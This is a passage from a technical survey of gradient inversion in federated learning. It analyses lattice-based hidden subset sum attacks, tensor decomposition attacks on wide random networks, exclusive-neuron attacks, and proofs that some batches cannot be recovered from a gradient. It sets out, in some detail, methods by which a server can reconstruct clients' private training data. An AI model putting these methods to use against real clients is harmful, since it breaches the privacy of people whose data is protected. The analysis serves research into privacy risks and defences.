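Systems of quadratic equations are hard to solve in general, but with enough equations we can treat every product of two unknowns as a new unknown, which makes the system linear. Here there are three products (w₁², w₁w₂ and w₂²) and three equations. They yield w₁w₂ = w₁, so the only nonzero solutions are (0, 1) and (1, 1), which correspond to the two activation patterns. In general there are (B² + B)/2 products and each neuron gives one equation, so the method needs roughly B²/2 neurons and about B⁶ arithmetic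 operations.

Coron and Gini (2021) added a third method in *Provably Solving the Hidden Subset Sum Problem via Statistical Learning*. Each neuron's row in the LLL basis, treated as a point in B dimensions, is a random corner of a skewed box. Given enough corners, a learning algorithm can estimate the edges of the box, which determine the activation patterns up to small errors that rounding to 0 or 1 removes. This is the only one of the three methods proven to run in polynomial time, but the proven version needs a huge number of neurons. In practice they used FastICA, a standard algorithm for separating mixed signals, with about B² neurons. At B = 250 it took 76 seconds, while solving the quadratic equations had taken 45 minutes.

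### Where the ninth power comes from

All three methods begin with the same two uses of LLL. Coron and Gini estimated how much computation these take in the 2020 paper. Li and colleagues repeat the estimates but use M for the number of first-layer neurons.

| Neurons used (M) | Binary digits in Q | First LLL | Second LLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| far more than B | BM | M⁷B² | M⁹/B² |
| B² | B³ | B¹⁶ | B¹⁶ |
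| 2B | B² | B⁹ | B⁷ |
| B + 1 | B² log B | B⁹ log² B | B⁷ log² B |

A wide layer need not make the attack slower, because the attacker can ignore surplus rows of the gradient. Keeping 2B rows is a good choice. The first LLL then works in about 2B dimensions on numbers of about B² bits. The dimension contributes a factor of B⁵ to the running time, and the length of the numbers contributes a factor of B⁴, because schoolbook multiplication takes time proportional to the square of that length. For the methods that need more neurons, Coron and Gini also avoid the B¹⁶ in the second row by running LLL on only the first 2B rows and processing the rest with little computation.

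Because the running time grows as B⁹, doubling the batch size multiplies it by 2⁹ = 512, and a batch ten times as large takes a billion times as long. Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to secure aggregation, under which the server learns only the average of N clients' gradients. That average is the gradient of one batch of NB examples, so the running time grows as N⁹B⁹.

These factors offer less protection than they seem to, partly because small batches take so little time to attack. Ten clients with ten examples each make a batch of 100. On one ordinary PC, the Nguyen–Stern attack took 18 seconds for 90 hidden numbers and 50 seconds for 110, using only 220 rows for the larger problem. The measured time also grows more slowly than the formula suggests, at least at these sizes. Coron and Gini's method with quadratic equations took 153 seconds for 110 hidden numbers and 124 minutes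 for 220, which is about 49 times as long, compared with 512 times under the formula.

Aggregation does help once the combined batch has more examples than the first layer has neurons. That layer's gradient then contains fewer numbers than the data, so it cannot determine the data by itself. In a layer of 500 neurons, this happens with 51 clients that have ten examples each. These clients are protected because the gradient lacks information, not because of the ninth-power growth in computation.

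### What the experiments attacked

Li and colleagues simulated ten clients on three datasets: small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), and shopping histories of 600 yes-or-no entries (Purchase). They used a network with layers of 500, 100 and 10 neurons for the images, and one with layers of 1,024, 512, 256 and 100 for the shopping histories. The trained networks correctly classified about 54 per cent of test examples from CIFAR-10, 98 per cent from MNIST and 90 per cent from Purchase.

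For batches of ten, they gave each of the three attacks 300 randomly selected rows and 20 randomly selected columns of the gradient. The reconstructions had zero error across 500 examples from each dataset. The attacks were also exact on 40 images from a single class, such as cats. Many earlier attacks fail on such batches because they assume that no two images share a label.

They then varied the number of rows from 10 to 500 for batches of ten, training 50 models per dataset. Using all 500 rows worked but was very slow, and a moderate number was just as reliable. Running time rose steeply with batch size. Coron and Gini's two methods were generally faster than Nguyen and Stern's.

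It is less clear what these matrices were. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Hardness of Input Reconstruction Attack via Gradient Sharing*, reports a similar test with 300 neurons and 20 images that used randomly generated zeros and ones, so only the formula came from a network. The later version describes the input as gradient information from the networks above. But the algorithms recover only matrices of zeros and ones, and the sensitivities of a trained classifier do not have this form. Li and colleagues do not explain how they obtained such matrices from the networks. Most likely they kept the activation patterns and set the loss factors to one, as in their analysis.

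By Coron and Gini's count, the quadratic equations need about 820 neurons for 40 examples, but the network that Li and colleagues describe for the images in the 40-cat test has only 500 in its first layer.

The experiments do confirm that the lattice attacks extend to many columns at once and recover images exactly when the sensitivities are zeros and ones. They are not good evidence that a server could do the same with the gradients that clients send. (*SPEAR* provides better evidence of that, by a different method.)

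### Why the ninth power is not a barrier

A running time of B⁹ is polynomial, so the binary problem is easy by the standards of complexity theory. This figure describes particular algorithms and is not a lower bound, and these algorithms have improved quickly. The problem with 170 hidden numbers that took 447 minutes by the Nguyen–Stern method took 20 minutes with quadratic equations and 17 with FastICA. *The Hidden Lattice Problem* (Notarnicola and Wiese, 2021) gives an alternative to the LLL stage that is often faster still.

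Li and colleagues also stress that the hidden problem extends subset sum, which is NP-complete, but this implies little about its difficulty, which depends on the parameters. *On the Hardness of the Hidden Subset Sum Problem* (Gini, 2022) explains that the hidden problem is at least as hard as subset sum for some parameters, and gives polynomial-time algorithms for others. Nguyen and Stern argue that the difficulty is determined by the density, the number of hidden numbers divided by the number of binary digits in Q. At high density, Q is small, and the remainders look almost exactly like random numbers. At low density, Nguyen and Stern's attack works, and ordinary subset sum becomes easy too. In Coron and Gini's problem with 110 hidden numbers, Q has 1,592 binary digits, so the density is only 0.07.

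Gradients have no modulus. Li and colleagues add one to fit the definition of the hidden subset sum problem, but make it large enough to have no effect. The gradient version therefore lacks the small modulus that can make the cryptographic problem hard.

The server also has much more to work with than a cryptographer does, because a gradient gives one column of totals for every input number, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, while the cryptographic problem gives only one. Notarnicola and Wiese estimate that the number of digits needed in Q falls in proportion to the number of columns. This matters because the length of Q accounts for four of the nine powers of B.

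The server does not need LLL if the B examples are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, although Li and colleagues do not consider this. If a vector u is orthogonal to every column of DX, then (uD)X = 0, and independence implies uD = 0. Every such u is therefore orthogonal to all the hidden columns, however long u is. Since there are no coincidences like (50, −3, 0) to exclude, the server does not need short vectors and can use ordinary linear algebra to find the space that the hidden columns span. *SPEAR* begins with the same kind of factorization.

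The server still has to pick out the binary columns, which takes about B⁶ operations with quadratic equations if the layer has B²/2 neurons. The saving would be large, since LLL took 230 of the 233 minutes in Coron and Gini's FastICA run with 250 hidden numbers. The 20 columns that Li and colleagues selected for their batches of ten were enough for this shortcut, provided the columns had full rank. Li and colleagues list the effect of the data's dimension on running time as an open question.

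Li and colleagues also use the ninth power to explain why gradient matching does badly on batches of 128 or 256. But gradient matching does not solve hidden subset sums, and it can get stuck for reasons unrelated to the running time of LLL.

### Sensitivities that are not zero or one

If the hidden multipliers can be any whole numbers from 0 to c, the problem becomes the hidden linear combination problem. Li and colleagues suspect that real gradients, which are closer to this version, could take much more computation to invert when c is large.

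The experiments in Coron and Gini's 2021 paper give the conjecture some support. The quadratic equations turn into equations of degree c + 1, which soon become useless as c grows. An extended Nguyen–Stern attack depends only mildly on c but is still exponential in B. The FastICA attack appears polynomial in both B and c but needs far more neurons. For 130 hidden numbers, it took 5 minutes with 16,900 rows in the binary case, and 36 minutes with 273,000 rows when the multipliers ran from 0 to 10. Very few networks have a fully connected layer that wide. Representing sensitivities to three digits would already require c of around 1,000, and Coron and Gini know of no algorithm that is polynomial in both B and the number of digits of c.

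However, the conjecture could hold for hidden linear combinations but fail for gradients, because this version of the problem leaves out much of what the server knows. Coron and Gini draw the multipliers evenly from 0 to c, so zeros are rare when c is large. The sensitivity matrix of a ReLU network usually has many zeros, and attacks that exploit them don't need to guess the other values. The server also knows the network's weights, and it has the bias gradients, which Li and colleagues name as an unused source of information.

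There is even one kind of ordinary network for which the binary formulation is essentially exact. Take a network with a single hidden layer and a single output, such as a small model that predicts one yes-or-no outcome from a patient's record. The sensitivity of neuron m on example j is then the product of

- the neuron's output weight, which the server knows
- the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which depends only on the example
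- a 1 or 0 for whether the example activates the neuron

If a neuron's output weight is not zero, the server can divide that neuron's row of the gradient by it. Each row is then a subset sum of the examples, with each example multiplied by its own loss derivative. The bias gradient acts like an extra input that equals 1 in every example, so solving for it gives the loss derivatives, and the server can divide by them to recover the original data. The multiplied examples are no longer whole numbers, which makes lattice methods harder to apply, but linear algebra and the quadratic equations still work.

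This does not extend to deeper networks, including those of Li and colleagues. With more layers, the sensitivity also depends on which later neurons the example activates, so dividing rows and rescaling examples no longer reduces the sensitivities to zeros and ones.

### A hardness result or an attack?

The earlier version of the paper has "hardness" in its title, and the later one is called *Perfect Gradient Inversion*. Both versions have the same formulation, the same algorithms and the same ninth power.

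The mapping fits the later title better. A proof that inversion is hard has to express instances of a hard problem as gradients, as the 3SAT construction in the previous section did. Li and colleagues do the reverse and express a gradient as a hidden subset sum. Anyone who can solve hidden subset sums can therefore invert these gradients, so inversion is at most as hard as that problem. It may be much easier, and it is when there are many columns and no modulus. The earlier version acknowledges that the hardness of the hidden subset sum problem is not completely understood. It does establish that the running time of the known lattice attacks rises steeply with batch size.

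If the first layer is fully connected and its sensitivities are zeros and ones, the attack recovers every pixel exactly, so "perfect" is accurate. For the gradients of an ordinary multi-layer classifier, the later paper only conjectures that the attack takes more computation.

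## The case against hardness: a polynomial-time algorithm for wide networks

The lattice attacks of Li and colleagues do not use the network's weights, although every server has them. Using the weights, Wang and colleagues prove that if they are random and the first layer is wide enough, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximately recover a whole batch from one gradient. Their attack works on an untrained network, whereas many earlier researchers had concluded that an attacker should wait until training has made the network memorise some of its data.

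### One number per neuron

The network has a single hidden layer of M neurons. For an input x, neuron m outputs σ(w_m·x), where w_m is its weight vector and σ is the activation function. The network outputs the average of these M values. The loss is the squared error, and the server draws every first-layer weight independently from the standard normal distribution.

The attack uses the gradient for the output weights, which has one number per neuron. Apart from constant factors, the number for neuron m is

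g_m = r₁σ(w_m·x₁) + … + r_Bσ(w_m·x_B)

where r_j is the residual of example j, the network's output minus the correct label. The residuals depend on all the weights, but the output of a wide network averages over so many random neurons that it hardly matters which weights the server drew. The residuals are then practically constants, and g_m is the value of one fixed function g at the random point w_m. The server has M such values and wants the examples, which are hidden inside g.

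Stein's lemma, a result from statistics, extracts them. If w is a standard normal number, the average of g(w) times a suitable polynomial in w equals the average of a derivative of g. For the third derivative, the polynomial is w³ − 3w. Suppose σ(t) = t³ and the batch is a single number x with a residual of 1. Then g(w) = w³x³, and its third derivative is 6x³. The average of w³x³(w³ − 3w) is also 6x³, because the average of w⁶ − 3w⁴ is 15 − 9 = 6. The server can't differentiate g because it only has values at random points, but it can compute x³ from this average.

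With d input numbers, the polynomial becomes a d × d × d table, H₃(w). Its entry at position (a, b, c) is the product of the weights w_a, w_b and w_c, with a correction when two of the positions coincide. The server multiplies each neuron's table by g_m and averages over the neurons:

T = (g₁H₃(w₁) + … + g_M H₃(w_M)) / M ≈ λ(r₁ x₁⊗x₁⊗x₁ + … + r_B x_B⊗x_B⊗x_B)

Here x⊗x⊗x is the table of all products of three entries of x, and λ is the average of σ's third derivative over standard normal inputs (for examples of length 1). Such a table is a tensor of order 3, and splitting T into the terms on the right is called tensor decomposition. The server gets the examples from the terms and the labels from their coefficients.

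### Why products of three

Products of two entries would be much easier to handle, but they don't contain enough information. Take the examples (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with a coefficient of 1, and compare them with another pair.

| | True batch: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Impostor: (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of products of two entries (11, 12, 22) | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Sums of products of three entries (111, 112, 122, 222) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | −0.296, 0.672, 0.096, 0.728 |

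The sums of pairs agree, and they would agree for any other rotation of the two examples. The sums of triples differ, and the server can recover the examples from them. Fixing the last index of T at 1 or 2 gives a 2 × 2 matrix. For the true batch, adding twice the matrix for index 1 to the matrix for index 2 gives a matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvectors, the directions that it only stretches, are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The same steps applied to the impostor's tensor give (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The third index lets the server weight each example differently, so it can tell the true batch from its rotations.

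Real examples are rarely perpendicular, so Wang and colleagues first use products of two entries to find the span of the batch, the set of all weighted sums of its examples. Restricting the tensor to this span shrinks it from d × d × d to B × B × B. They then look for directions that fit many random mixtures of the tensor's matrices at once (100 in their experiments).

The attack fails for a quadratic activation, σ(t) = t², because the third derivative is zero and T therefore carries no information about the batch. No other method can do better without outside information, because the gradient depends on the batch only through the residual-weighted sums of pairs. In the table above, an impostor with suitable real-valued labels would match every entry of the gradient. The server learns the span of the batch but cannot tell which points in it are the examples. With a linear activation, it learns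 only a single weighted sum of all the examples.

ReLU's third derivative also averages to zero by symmetry, but its fourth does not. The server therefore computes a fourth-order tensor and collapses one index to get a third-order tensor.

### The theorem

The guarantee holds under these conditions:

- The network has one hidden layer, no biases and a squared-error loss. The server knows the weights, which are standard normal in the first layer and 1/M in the output layer.
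- Every example has length 1 and a label of 1 or −1.
- The examples are linearly independent. The smallest singular value π of the data matrix measures how far they are from being dependent. It is 1 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are dependent.
- The slope of the activation function never exceeds 1. Its second or third derivative must have a non-zero average, and so must its third or fourth. Write c for the smaller of the two averages that the attack uses.
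- The batch size B is at most about d^(1/4).
- The width M is at least about d/(c²π⁴).

With high probability over the random weights, the root-mean-square distance between the recovered and the true examples is then at most about

√(d/M) / (cπ²)

and the labels are exactly right. The decomposition takes about BMd steps, which is B times the number of first-layer weights. The chance lies entirely in the weights, so the guarantee covers any batch that meets the conditions, however unusual its examples.

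The word "about" hides constants, logarithms and powers of B. *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the original paper, includes one of these powers and gives the error as B√(d/M). For eight CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 numbers each, an error of 0.1 would then need about 20 million neurons, even if the images were perpendicular and the remaining constants were 1. The first layer alone would have 60 billion weights. Similar examples require even wider networks. If two examples have a cosine similarity of 0.9, π² is 0.1, so the error bound is ten times as large as for perpendicular examples and the required width is a hundred times as large. Photographs with only positive pixel values are often this similar unless the client subtracts the average first.

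The proof limits the batch size B to about d^(1/4), which is about 5 for handwritten digits with 784 pixels and about 20 for colour photographs at 224 × 224. This limit is less of a barrier than it looks, because it seems to come from how the proof bounds its errors. The error in finding the span is about B√(d/M) and the error in decomposing the smaller tensor is about B³/√M, so the span error dominates as long as B is below d^(1/4). For larger batches, the proof still appears to work if the number of neurons M is much larger than B⁶, which is polynomial but means more than a billion neurons for a batch of 32. Wang and colleagues remark that finer estimates could improve the dependence on B.

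Some of the required width is unavoidable for this method, because the output-layer gradient contains only M numbers and the batch contains Bd. If the server uses nothing else, M must be at least about Bd. The first-layer gradient contains Md numbers, so by counting alone a width of about B could be enough. Wang and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm gets close to that, but their variant that uses the first-layer gradient was more accurate in their tests.

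Those tests were small. The main one used 5,000 neurons and a batch of two artificial examples, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Reconstruction errors were low with tanh, sigmoid and σ(t) = t² + t³ as activation functions. Another test recovered pairs of handwritten digits, again with t² + t³. The theorem requires an activation function with a bounded slope, so it does not cover t² + t³.

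The theorem also has a gap for tanh. If an example is replaced by its negative and its label is flipped, the output of a tanh network without biases changes sign, and so does the residual. The sign changes in the example and the residual cancel in every entry of the gradient, so the server cannot tell (x, 1) from (−x, −1), although the theorem promises correct labels. Adding a large constant to the network's output closes the gap by making all residuals positive. Wang and colleagues propose this for a different purpose and did it in their experiments. The ambiguity hardly matters for photographs, since a negative is easy to recognise.

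### Two NP-hard problems on the way

Reconstructing even one example from its gradient is NP-hard in general, as the 3SAT network with a hard gradient showed. Wang and colleagues cite a theorem by Lei and colleagues for this, but that theorem concerns outputs, not gradients. Tensor decomposition is also NP-hard in general. Johan Håstad proved in 1989 that finding the smallest number of terms that add up to a given tensor is NP-complete, and Christopher Hillar and Lek-Heng Lim later proved that most natural tensor problems are NP-hard.

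The algorithm's assumptions exclude the inputs used in both hardness results. The weights of a 3SAT network encode the clauses of a formula, which random weights will practically never do. The algorithm also assumes that the tensor's terms are linearly independent, so they can be separated with eigenvectors, as in the example with two terms. A tensor that encodes a 3SAT instance must have dependent terms. The theorem and the NP-hardness proofs are therefore about different inputs, and the disagreement is over which of them resemble what clients send.

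### Batches larger than the input

If a batch has more examples than each input has coordinates, the examples cannot be linearly independent, so the eigenvector method fails. Unlike a matrix, a tensor can still have a unique decomposition with many more terms than dimensions. *Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials* (Wein, 2022) studies how many terms an efficient algorithm can handle when the terms are random.

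A random tensor of order 3 and dimension n has a unique decomposition with up to roughly n² terms, but known polynomial-time algorithms only work for fewer than about n^(3/2). Wein asks whether polynomial-time algorithms can close this gap. In his version, the entries of every term are random signs, and the algorithm has to find the one term that is slightly larger than the others. He considers algorithms whose output is a polynomial in the tensor's entries. Well below n^(3/2) terms, polynomials of degree about log n recover the larger term almost perfectly. Well above it, even polynomials whose degree is a small power of n do no better than a constant guess. This remains true if the algorithm also receives the sums of single entries and of pairs.

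The evidence is good, but it doesn't prove hardness. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) explain the conjecture behind it in their survey, *High-Dimensional Statistics*. The conjecture is that for many natural statistical problems, polynomials of logarithmic degree are as powerful as all polynomial-time algorithms. It has predicted the limits of known algorithms in a long list of problems, but researchers have found exceptions, where efficient algorithms exploit special structure in high-degree polynomials. Wein mentions a trivial exception for his own problem. If the large term has a coefficient of, say, 1.1 and the others have 1, the fractional parts of the tensor's entries reveal the large term. A little noise makes this method fail.

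For gradient inversion, d plays the role of n and the batch size is the number of terms. The thresholds in the table ignore constants and logarithms.

| Batch size | Example: d = 784 | Decomposing the order-3 tensor |
|---|---|---|
| up to d | up to 784 | easy if the examples are linearly independent |
| d to d^(3/2) | 784 to 22,000 | polynomial time for random examples |
| d^(3/2) to d² | 22,000 to 615,000 | unique for random examples, but probably hard |
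| far above d² | far above 615,000 | more unknowns than equations |

The hard range starts at batch sizes far larger than anyone uses for images. It could matter for records with few entries, or when the server sees only the sum of many clients' gradients. With 20 entries per record, d^(3/2) is only about 89. But at that size, a result about large n is not very informative, because even an exponential algorithm may finish quickly.

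If the prediction is right, the order-3 tensor completely determines some batches that no efficient algorithm can extract from it. This time the hardness would hold in the average case.

The gradient could still reveal these batches. The server can also compute tensors of higher order for many activation functions, and the threshold for order k is n^(k/2). Moving from order 3 to order 4 raises it from 22,000 to 615,000 for digits. This probably requires a much wider network, since a tensor of higher order has more entries to estimate. The server also has the first-layer gradient, and attacks that use the zeros of ReLU, such as *SPEAR++* and that of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, never form a tensor. Extending Wein's result to gradients would require showing that an algorithm for inverting gradients could also decompose random tensors. Wang and colleagues show the reverse, that an algorithm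 for decomposing tensors can invert gradients.

Real data could also be harder than Wein's random signs. The order-3 algorithms that handle nearly n^(3/2) terms depend heavily on the terms being random, and those with weaker assumptions work only up to about n terms. A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical. The first algorithm to reach n^(3/2) used sum-of-squares programming, and Maleki and colleagues cite an estimate that a degree-6 sum-of-squares program with 100 variables would need around a petabyte of memory. A faster algorithm has since reached the same threshold.

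### Trained weights

The attack by Wang and colleagues relies on random weights, which a network has only at the start of training. After the first update the weights depend on the clients' data, so Stein's lemma no longer applies exactly. In a very wide network each step moves the weights so little that the attack might still work for a while, and Liu and colleagues use this idea to extend the error bound to a client that takes two local steps. The same argument does not justify the approximation over a full training run. The residuals also shrink as the network learns, so well-fitted examples contribute less to the tensor. A server could send fresh random weights in every round, but that would make it an active server, and active servers have easier attacks.

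The proof of the attack's error bound depends on the weights being Gaussian. When a client sends only the largest entries of its gradient, the neurons that remain no longer have Gaussian weights, and Liu and colleagues could not prove any error bound.

Two papers from 2026 replace some of the conditions, but both study a different problem, in which the attacker has the weights of a fully trained network and wants the training data. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does not require random weights. In a two-layer network that has finished training as a classifier, each neuron's weights satisfy an equation involving a tensor of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. With enough different neurons, the attacker can solve for the tensor and decompose it. The activation function must be a polynomial of degree 3 or more, and the attack fails for linear and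 quadratic activations for the same reason as before. A cubic activation requires at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons, or 307,720 for handwritten digits, whereas the earlier condition on width was linear in d.

In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) keep the random first layer fixed and train only the output layer. They prove that if the network is wide enough, the attacker's reconstruction contains, for every training example, a point that is closer to it than any two training examples are to each other. The required width grows in proportion to d, or to the dimension of a smaller subspace if the data lie in one. The subspace result is encouraging for attackers because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. But the guarantee assumes that the attacker finds the exact optimum of a difficult optimisation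 problem, so it shows that the information needed for reconstruction is present, but not how long recovering it would take.

Neither result gives a polynomial-time attack on one gradient from a partly trained network.

### Deep and convolutional networks

Deployed networks are also rarely shallow and wide. The theorem requires many more neurons than inputs, but the digit network in the original federated learning experiments has 200 neurons in each hidden layer for 784 inputs, and Li and colleagues' image networks are narrower than their input too.

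For deeper networks, the conference paper by Wang and colleagues describes an active attack in which the server sets the early layers to copy the input forward to the last hidden layer and applies the two-layer attack there. A longer version of the paper adds a passive attack on networks whose layers all have random weights. This attack can invert layers with tanh or sigmoid activations one by one, and in principle it can invert random ReLU layers that have several times as many neurons as inputs. Any error in the last hidden layer may grow as the attack works back to the input. Wang and colleagues leave convolutional layers to future work.

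Liu and colleagues call the original design impractical and combine it with gradient matching. They attack ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, after one epoch of training on CIFAR-10. The tensor method estimates the representations that enter the last part of the network, and gradient matching then searches for images that reproduce both the observed gradient and the estimated representations. On a measure of perceptual distance, where lower is better, their reconstructions scored 0.15 for batches of 32, compared with 0.45 for Geiping and colleagues' attack and 0.24 for one that uses a generative image model.

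It's hard to say how much of this improvement comes from the tensors, because the new attack also generates its images with an untrained convolutional network, which favours natural-looking pictures, and assumes the server knows the batch's normalisation statistics. When several images belonged to the same class, the tensor step could not separate their representations and recovered only the span, much as it would with a quadratic activation. The attack also requires what Liu and colleagues describe as minimal malicious modifications of the model, although they refer to an honest-but-curious server in their conclusion.

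Wang and colleagues argue from their theorem that attacks are more likely to fail because the optimisation gets stuck than because the gradient contains too little information, since linearly independent examples are identifiable from a single gradient. Other researchers had conjectured that attackers also need prior knowledge about the data. Wang and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable for wide, fully connected networks with random weights. But they have proved identifiability only for networks of roughly that kind, and most of the failures occurred on trained convolutional networks, where the gradient may not contain enough information to reconstruct the data.

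## The third view: the gradient may not contain the data

An alternative to Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the gradient does not determine the data the attacker wants. If so, neither a better algorithm nor a larger computer would help. Counting equations and unknowns is the quickest way to see whether this can happen.

### Counting independent numbers

The entries of a gradient depend on one another, so comparing the number of weights with the number of unknowns overstates how much information the gradient contains. The first-layer gradient G = DX/B is a sum of B tables, one per example. Each table's rows are all multiples of one example, so each table has rank at most 1 and their sum has rank at most B. The rank of G also cannot exceed the number of rows M (the layer's width) or the number of columns d (the input dimension). A table of rank r with M rows and d columns contains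 only r(M + d − r) independent numbers.

Suppose ten colour photographs of 3,072 numbers each pass through a first layer of 500 neurons. The gradient of that layer's weights has 1,536,000 entries, but its rank is at most 10, so at most 35,620 of them are independent. The unknowns are 30,720 pixel values and 5,000 sensitivities, a total of 35,720, which is 100 more. Those 100 missing numbers are the entries of the 10 × 10 matrix Q. The bias gradient determines ten of them, so the attack by Bouros and Liavas can search over the remaining 90 numbers instead of 30,720 pixel values.

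With more than 500 photographs, the later layers would have to supply what this layer's gradient lacks.

A gradient often does not determine the training data, and this can happen even when it has more entries than the data has unknowns. Pan and colleagues study a network for greyscale medical images of 784 pixels, whose layers have 7, 512 and 11 neurons. Its gradient has 15,234 entries, while a batch of eight images has only 6,280 unknowns, including the labels. But the later layers receive only seven numbers per image from the first layer, or 56 for the batch, so their 9,739 gradient entries can determine at most those 56 numbers and the labels. Those 56 numbers and the first layer's 5,488 weight gradients give 5,544 values for 6,272 pixels, so different batches must share a gradient.

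### Neurons that only one example activates

Pan and colleagues try to determine which batches an attacker can reconstruct and which nobody can. They consider fully connected ReLU networks and count the neurons that only one example in the batch activates, which they call exclusively activated neurons. If the first layer has such a neuron, an attacker can recover its example by dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient. Their own attack works back from the last layer and doesn't require knowing the batch size or which neurons are exclusive.

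It requires every example to have at least two exclusive neurons in the last hidden layer and at least one in each of the other hidden layers. The gradient of the output weights has one row per class. In each row, the entry for a hidden neuron is the neuron's output times the loss derivative for that class, summed over the examples. The table shows five hidden neurons and two examples. The loss derivatives for classes 1 and 2 are −0.6 and 0.4 on the first example, and 0.1 and 0.3 on the second.

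| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output on example 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output on example 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Gradient, class 1 | −1.2 | −3 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Gradient, class 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Class 2 divided by class 1 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −4.33 | 3 | 3 |

The server sees only the two gradient rows. When it divides one by the other, an exclusive neuron's output cancels, leaving a ratio specific to its example. The server can therefore identify the exclusive neurons by their repeated ratios, and the number of distinct repeated ratios is the batch size. It can also infer the labels from the ratios, because under the usual classification loss only the true class has a negative derivative.

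The server then uses the gradient of the preceding layer. If only example 1 activates a neuron, the gradients of the weights into that neuron come from example 1 alone, so their non-zero entries show which earlier neurons example 1 activated. Repeating this layer by layer gives every activation pattern. Once the server knows the patterns and the loss derivatives, the gradient equation is linear in the inputs, and standard software can solve it. The scale of each example's loss derivatives is known only to within a narrow range. Pan and colleagues set it to two thirds of its upper limit, so their reconstructions are very good but not exact.

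On batches of eight that met the condition, with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, the attack always found the right labels. Its CIFAR-10 reconstructions reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 48 decibels, compared with 12.5 for the attack by Geiping and colleagues (images become recognisable at around 20). The condition is not rare in wide layers. With 1,000 neurons, more than 60 per cent of random batches of eight retinal images met it. For batches of up to 128, however, Pan and colleagues first altered the images slightly to create exclusive neurons, so those tests measure how well the attack works when the condition holds but not how often it holds.

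### Batches that share a gradient

The impossibility proof constructs the other batches explicitly. In one example, the first layer has a single neuron with weights (1, 1) and bias 0. The network's output is ReLU(t), and the loss is half the squared error, so the sensitivity is the output minus the target.

| | True batch | Impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | (3, 1) and (1, 1) | (4, 0) and (0.5, 1.5) |
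| Neuron's input t | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| Targets | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Sensitivities | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Sum of the weight gradients | (5, 3) | (5, 3) |

The impostor moves both examples along the direction (1, −1). The neuron's two weights are equal, so the changes to each example's two coordinates cancel and the neuron's output stays the same, as would everything in any later layer. The weight gradient of the first layer does depend on the examples themselves, but the moves are in the ratio 2 to −1 and the sensitivities are 1 and 2, so their contributions cancel in the sum.

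This generalises to any width. A direction that no first-layer neuron detects exists whenever the input has more numbers than the layer has neurons (d > M). The moves have to cancel at each of the M neurons, which gives M equations for B step sizes, and these have a non-zero solution whenever B > M. The impostors then form a space of at least (B − M)(d − M) dimensions. For eight images and seven neurons that is 777. (The proof by Pan and colleagues puts the dimension at B(d − M), or 6,216, but this leaves out the requirement that the moves cancel.)

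A batch can look quite different from the real data and still produce almost the same gradient. With seven neurons and eight medical images, Pan and colleagues produced a batch in which almost every image was unrecognisable, although its gradient differed from the true one by only about 10⁻⁸. With ten neurons, a pixel could change by as much as 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Their theorem also requires that no example has an exclusive neuron in the first layer, but the construction works without this condition. An exclusive neuron forces only its own example's step size to be zero. Division recovers that example, and the impostors differ from the real batch in the other examples. A lack of exclusive neurons does not protect a small batch either. If each of 25 examples activates each neuron with probability one half, independently of the others, the chance that a layer of 200 has any exclusive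 neurons is about one in 7,000. *SPEAR* nevertheless reconstructs batches of this size exactly. Its theorem, which *SPEAR++* also uses, assumes that the batch is no larger than the layer, and the impossibility result applies when the batch is larger. Pan and colleagues had left the cases between their two conditions open.

A batch smaller than the layer can still have impostors if the columns of the sensitivity matrix D are linearly dependent. For example, in a network with one hidden layer and one output, two examples that activate exactly the same neurons have sensitivities that are multiples of each other.

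### What the impossibility covers

The theorem applies to a fully connected ReLU network when the server knows the weights, has the exact average gradient of every weight and bias for one batch, and knows nothing about the data. Under these conditions it holds without exception, including for anything the server could compute from that gradient and any rounded, clipped or noisy version of it. If two batches produce the same gradient, nothing derived from it can distinguish them.

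The theorem does not cover a second gradient of the same batch, computed after the weights have changed. For the eight medical images, two gradients would provide up to 10,976 first-layer numbers to determine the 6,272 pixels, so the count would no longer rule out a unique answer. A client sends such gradients if it uses all its examples in every round.

The theorem also treats pixel values as arbitrary real numbers. Ordinary image files allow only 256 levels, and an impostor's pixels will almost always fall between them. Rounding them to the nearest level changes the gradient. When the unknowns are whole numbers, a single equation can determine several of them. For example, if a and b are whole numbers and a + √2·b exactly equals 3 + 2√2, then a must be 3 and b must be 2. An attacker who knows that the data are unprocessed 8-bit images therefore has information beyond the number of equations,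 though using it may take a lot of computation.

No such theorem exists for convolutional layers, but counting equations suggests that the attacker is worse off. A convolutional layer uses the same few weights at every position of the image, and Pan and colleagues note that its gradient may give far too few equations to determine the image.

They also say that batches rarely meet their condition by chance. With a layer of 500 neurons, a batch would need more than 500 examples to meet it. As a defence, they propose a narrow first layer without ReLU, so that every example activates every neuron. In a test with retinal images and a first layer of seven neurons, removing the ReLU lowered the signal-to-noise ratio of Geiping and colleagues' attack by about 20 per cent. But the ratio was below 10 decibels even without the defence. The attack had already failed, so this experiment is much weaker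 evidence than the proof.

### Is the defence strong or the attack weak?

Liu and colleagues point out that when any defence stops one attack, the defence may have removed the information from the gradient, or the attack may have been too weak to recover it.

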